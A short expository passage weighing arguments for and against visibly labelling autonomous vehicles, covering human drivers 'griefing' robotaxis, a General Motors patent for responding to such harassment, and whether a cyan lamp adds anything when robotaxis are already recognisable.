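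The argument against labelling AVs is that a label shows people which vehicles they can exploit or harass. Drivers who know that an AV will yield may cut in front of it, as in the game of chicken described earlier, forcing it to brake in front of any vehicle behind it. Tran and colleagues cite research on "griefing", in which people deliberately obstruct or provoke AVs. They also describe a General Motors patent for a system that responds to hostile behaviour by issuing warnings, changing route or notifying the authorities. The patent shows that General Motors took the problem seriously, but not how common the problem is.

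Both arguments have limited force for today's robotaxis, because bulky roof sensors and company logos already make many of them easy to recognise. People can identify a Waymo without a cyan lamp, whether they want to bully it or leave it extra room. A lamp would make more difference on a private car that looks like any other, but other drivers would learn less from it, because the same lamp could mark systems from many companies, each with its own way of stopping.
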